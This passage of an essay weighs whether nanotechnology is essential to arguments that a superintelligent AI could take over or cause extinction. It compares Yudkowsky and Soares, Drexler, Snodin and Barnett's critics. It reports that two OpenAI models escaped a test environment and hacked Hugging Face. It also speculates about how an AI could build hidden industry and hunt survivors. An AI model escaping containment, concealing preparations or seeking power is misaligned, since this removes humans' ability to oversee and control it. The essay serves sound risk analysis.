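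| AI would not want to harm people | Takeover would be unlikely by any route, but people could still misuse AI |

Even if correct, Richard Jones's objections to diamondoid machinery therefore do little to weaken the wider case for AI catastrophe. titotal's argument that laboratory work would hold an AI back would, if correct, weaken that case much more, because it also applies to new diseases and robots.

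### Routes that nobody can name

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity even if people had ruled out every route they could name. They compare this to chess, where a player can be confident of losing to a much stronger program without knowing which moves it will make.

The comparison supports their view only if the AI has enough resources. Chess programs start with the same pieces as their opponents, and even a perfect player cannot win with only a king. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, made the related objection to Bostrom that a large gain in intelligence might bring a much smaller gain in power. An elephant has a much larger brain than a mouse, but people owe their power over the world to more than brain size.

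Experts can fail to see a weapon coming. Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman, as "an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. But the physicists building the bomb could explain how it would work. Leahy's mistake is a much better reason not to trust experts outside their field than to believe that some unknown weapon must always exist.

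Critics also complain that nobody could test such a claim. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that no data could refute Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, mainly meaning their theory that AIs will have alien motives. If an AI is helpful, Yudkowsky and Soares can say that this is little evidence of what it really wants. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office, who might be planning to poison everyone, but that nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

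Barnett and colleagues do not discuss nanotechnology, but their complaint can be extended to weapons. Someone who rules out nanofactories may be told that the AI would use biology, or some other method if biology is ruled out too. In a passage they quote, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that a powerful AI could "invent new kinds of biotechnology (or whatever else it would do)", and no experiment can rule out a method that is left unspecified.

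The opposite claim is just as hard to test, because nobody can check every technology that physics allows and show that none would be enough. A claim can also be true before anyone can test it. Still, people should be cautious about claims they cannot check, including confident predictions that everyone will die and assurances that nobody could find a way to kill everyone.

More specific scenarios would give both sides something to test. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), warnings of extinction remain mostly vague, and few explain step by step how today's AI could lead to a catastrophe. But each added step makes a scenario less likely and gives critics another claim to dispute, as Yudkowsky found with "diamondoid bacteria". Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought AI companies were acting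 irresponsibly, admitted in an ABC News report that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". In the same report, the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade dismissed the doomsday arguments as "sci-fi".

Hacking provides a partial test of whether AI can find methods that people did not foresee. According to Klare, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, getting past defences that people had trusted. This makes unexpected attacks by a superintelligence more plausible, at least on computers. A program can try thousands of attacks on software and learn almost at once which work, but an inventor of physical weapons would usually have to wait for experiments.

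Nanotechnology was useful to Yudkowsky because it seemed to avoid this problem. He could offer sceptics a specific technology, backed by published calculations, as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. If that technology proved impossible, he would need another equally powerful example or would have to rely more on methods that nobody can describe.

### Is nanotechnology worth studying on its own?

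Drexler, who has more reason than most to emphasise APM, now writes that "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary". In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he tells readers they can largely set nanotechnology aside when considering his other proposals for AI. He may partly want to protect those proposals from nanotechnology's reputation, which he thinks confusion and science fiction have damaged. But he also expects more ordinary uses of AI to have effects similar to those of nanotechnology.

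Ben Snodin, a researcher with a relevant PhD, argued in 2022 for studying nanotechnology a little more. His estimates covered any machinery that could make a wide range of products about as well as a nanofactory, whether or not it used stiff parts. He guessed that such machinery had a 20–70% chance of being possible at all and a 4–5% chance of arriving by 2040. He put the chance that it would arrive by 2040 and before AI transformed the world at 1–2%.

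Even a 1% chance could justify some work to prepare for a technology that might make terrible weapons widely available. Snodin thought that the equivalent of at most half a full-time person had been working on this, and suggested that two or three people should spend at least half their time on it within three years. They would study when the technology might arrive, watch for signs of faster progress and plan for its effects. Snodin did not want them to speed up its development, because nobody knew whether it would make the world safer and progress might be hard to reverse.

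He expected many years of warning, which was a reason to keep the effort small. He also guessed that $10 million to $100 million a year was going to fairly well-directed research, mostly on probe microscopes, which he did not consider the most promising approach. One of the two main projects he named was at Canadian Bank Note. Its subsidiary CBN Nano later learned to place carbon pairs on silicon, which would have given a small group watching the field something to report.

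The research would need a different emphasis now that advanced AI looks likely to come before nanofactories. It would be most useful if it identified which steps towards APM an AI could take by itself and which would require equipment or materials that people could monitor.

### What would change if nanotechnology were impossible

If it were impossible to build a nanofactory, or an artificial replicator better than a living cell, AI could still help people start a pandemic or a nuclear war, and an AI might still take power by other means. Ruling out these technologies would make more difference to how fast an AI could become independent of people, how well it could hide its preparations and whether it could kill everyone.

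An AI without nanofactories would have to expand through mines, ordinary factories, robots and power stations. Even if a fully automated industry doubled in size every year, it would take ten years to grow a thousandfold. The factory in *Nanosystems* could grow that much in 28 hours. A disease or a cyberattack could still do damage within weeks, but an AI that still needed human industry would have reason to delay such an attack.

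Slower growth would also weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that people will get only one try at making a superintelligence safe. They imagine a gap between an AI too weak to kill everyone and one that could not fail to. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in between, and compare AIs in that period to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. That comparison is more convincing if an AI needs years to build its own industry. It is less reassuring about diseases, because a single mistake with one could still be irreversible.

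Without nanotechnology, the preparations would also be harder to hide. A nanofactory might fit on a laboratory bench, but an industry large enough to keep an AI running without people would be visible from space. Small biological laboratories and stolen computer access would still be easy to hide. An AI might not need to hide the industry if companies and governments built it willingly. They would have good commercial and military reasons to buy more robots, and might notice the danger only when they could no longer do without the robots.

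If self-replicating nanotechnology were proved impossible, extinction would become the hardest outcome to cause directly. An attack that left fewer than 3,000 survivors out of about 8.2 billion people would have to kill all but one person in 2.7 million. Replicators that spread everywhere might do that, but a disease would have to reach people on remote islands and in sealed shelters who knew it was coming. An AI that had already taken control could still hunt survivors slowly with robots, so the proof would do more to delay extinction than to prevent it.

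If a narrower discovery showed that copying errors at room temperature ruled out free-living replicators but that refrigerated nanofactories still worked, an AI could still expand as quickly as Drexler calculated. It would lose its easiest way of reaching isolated survivors, but it could mass-produce robots to look for them.
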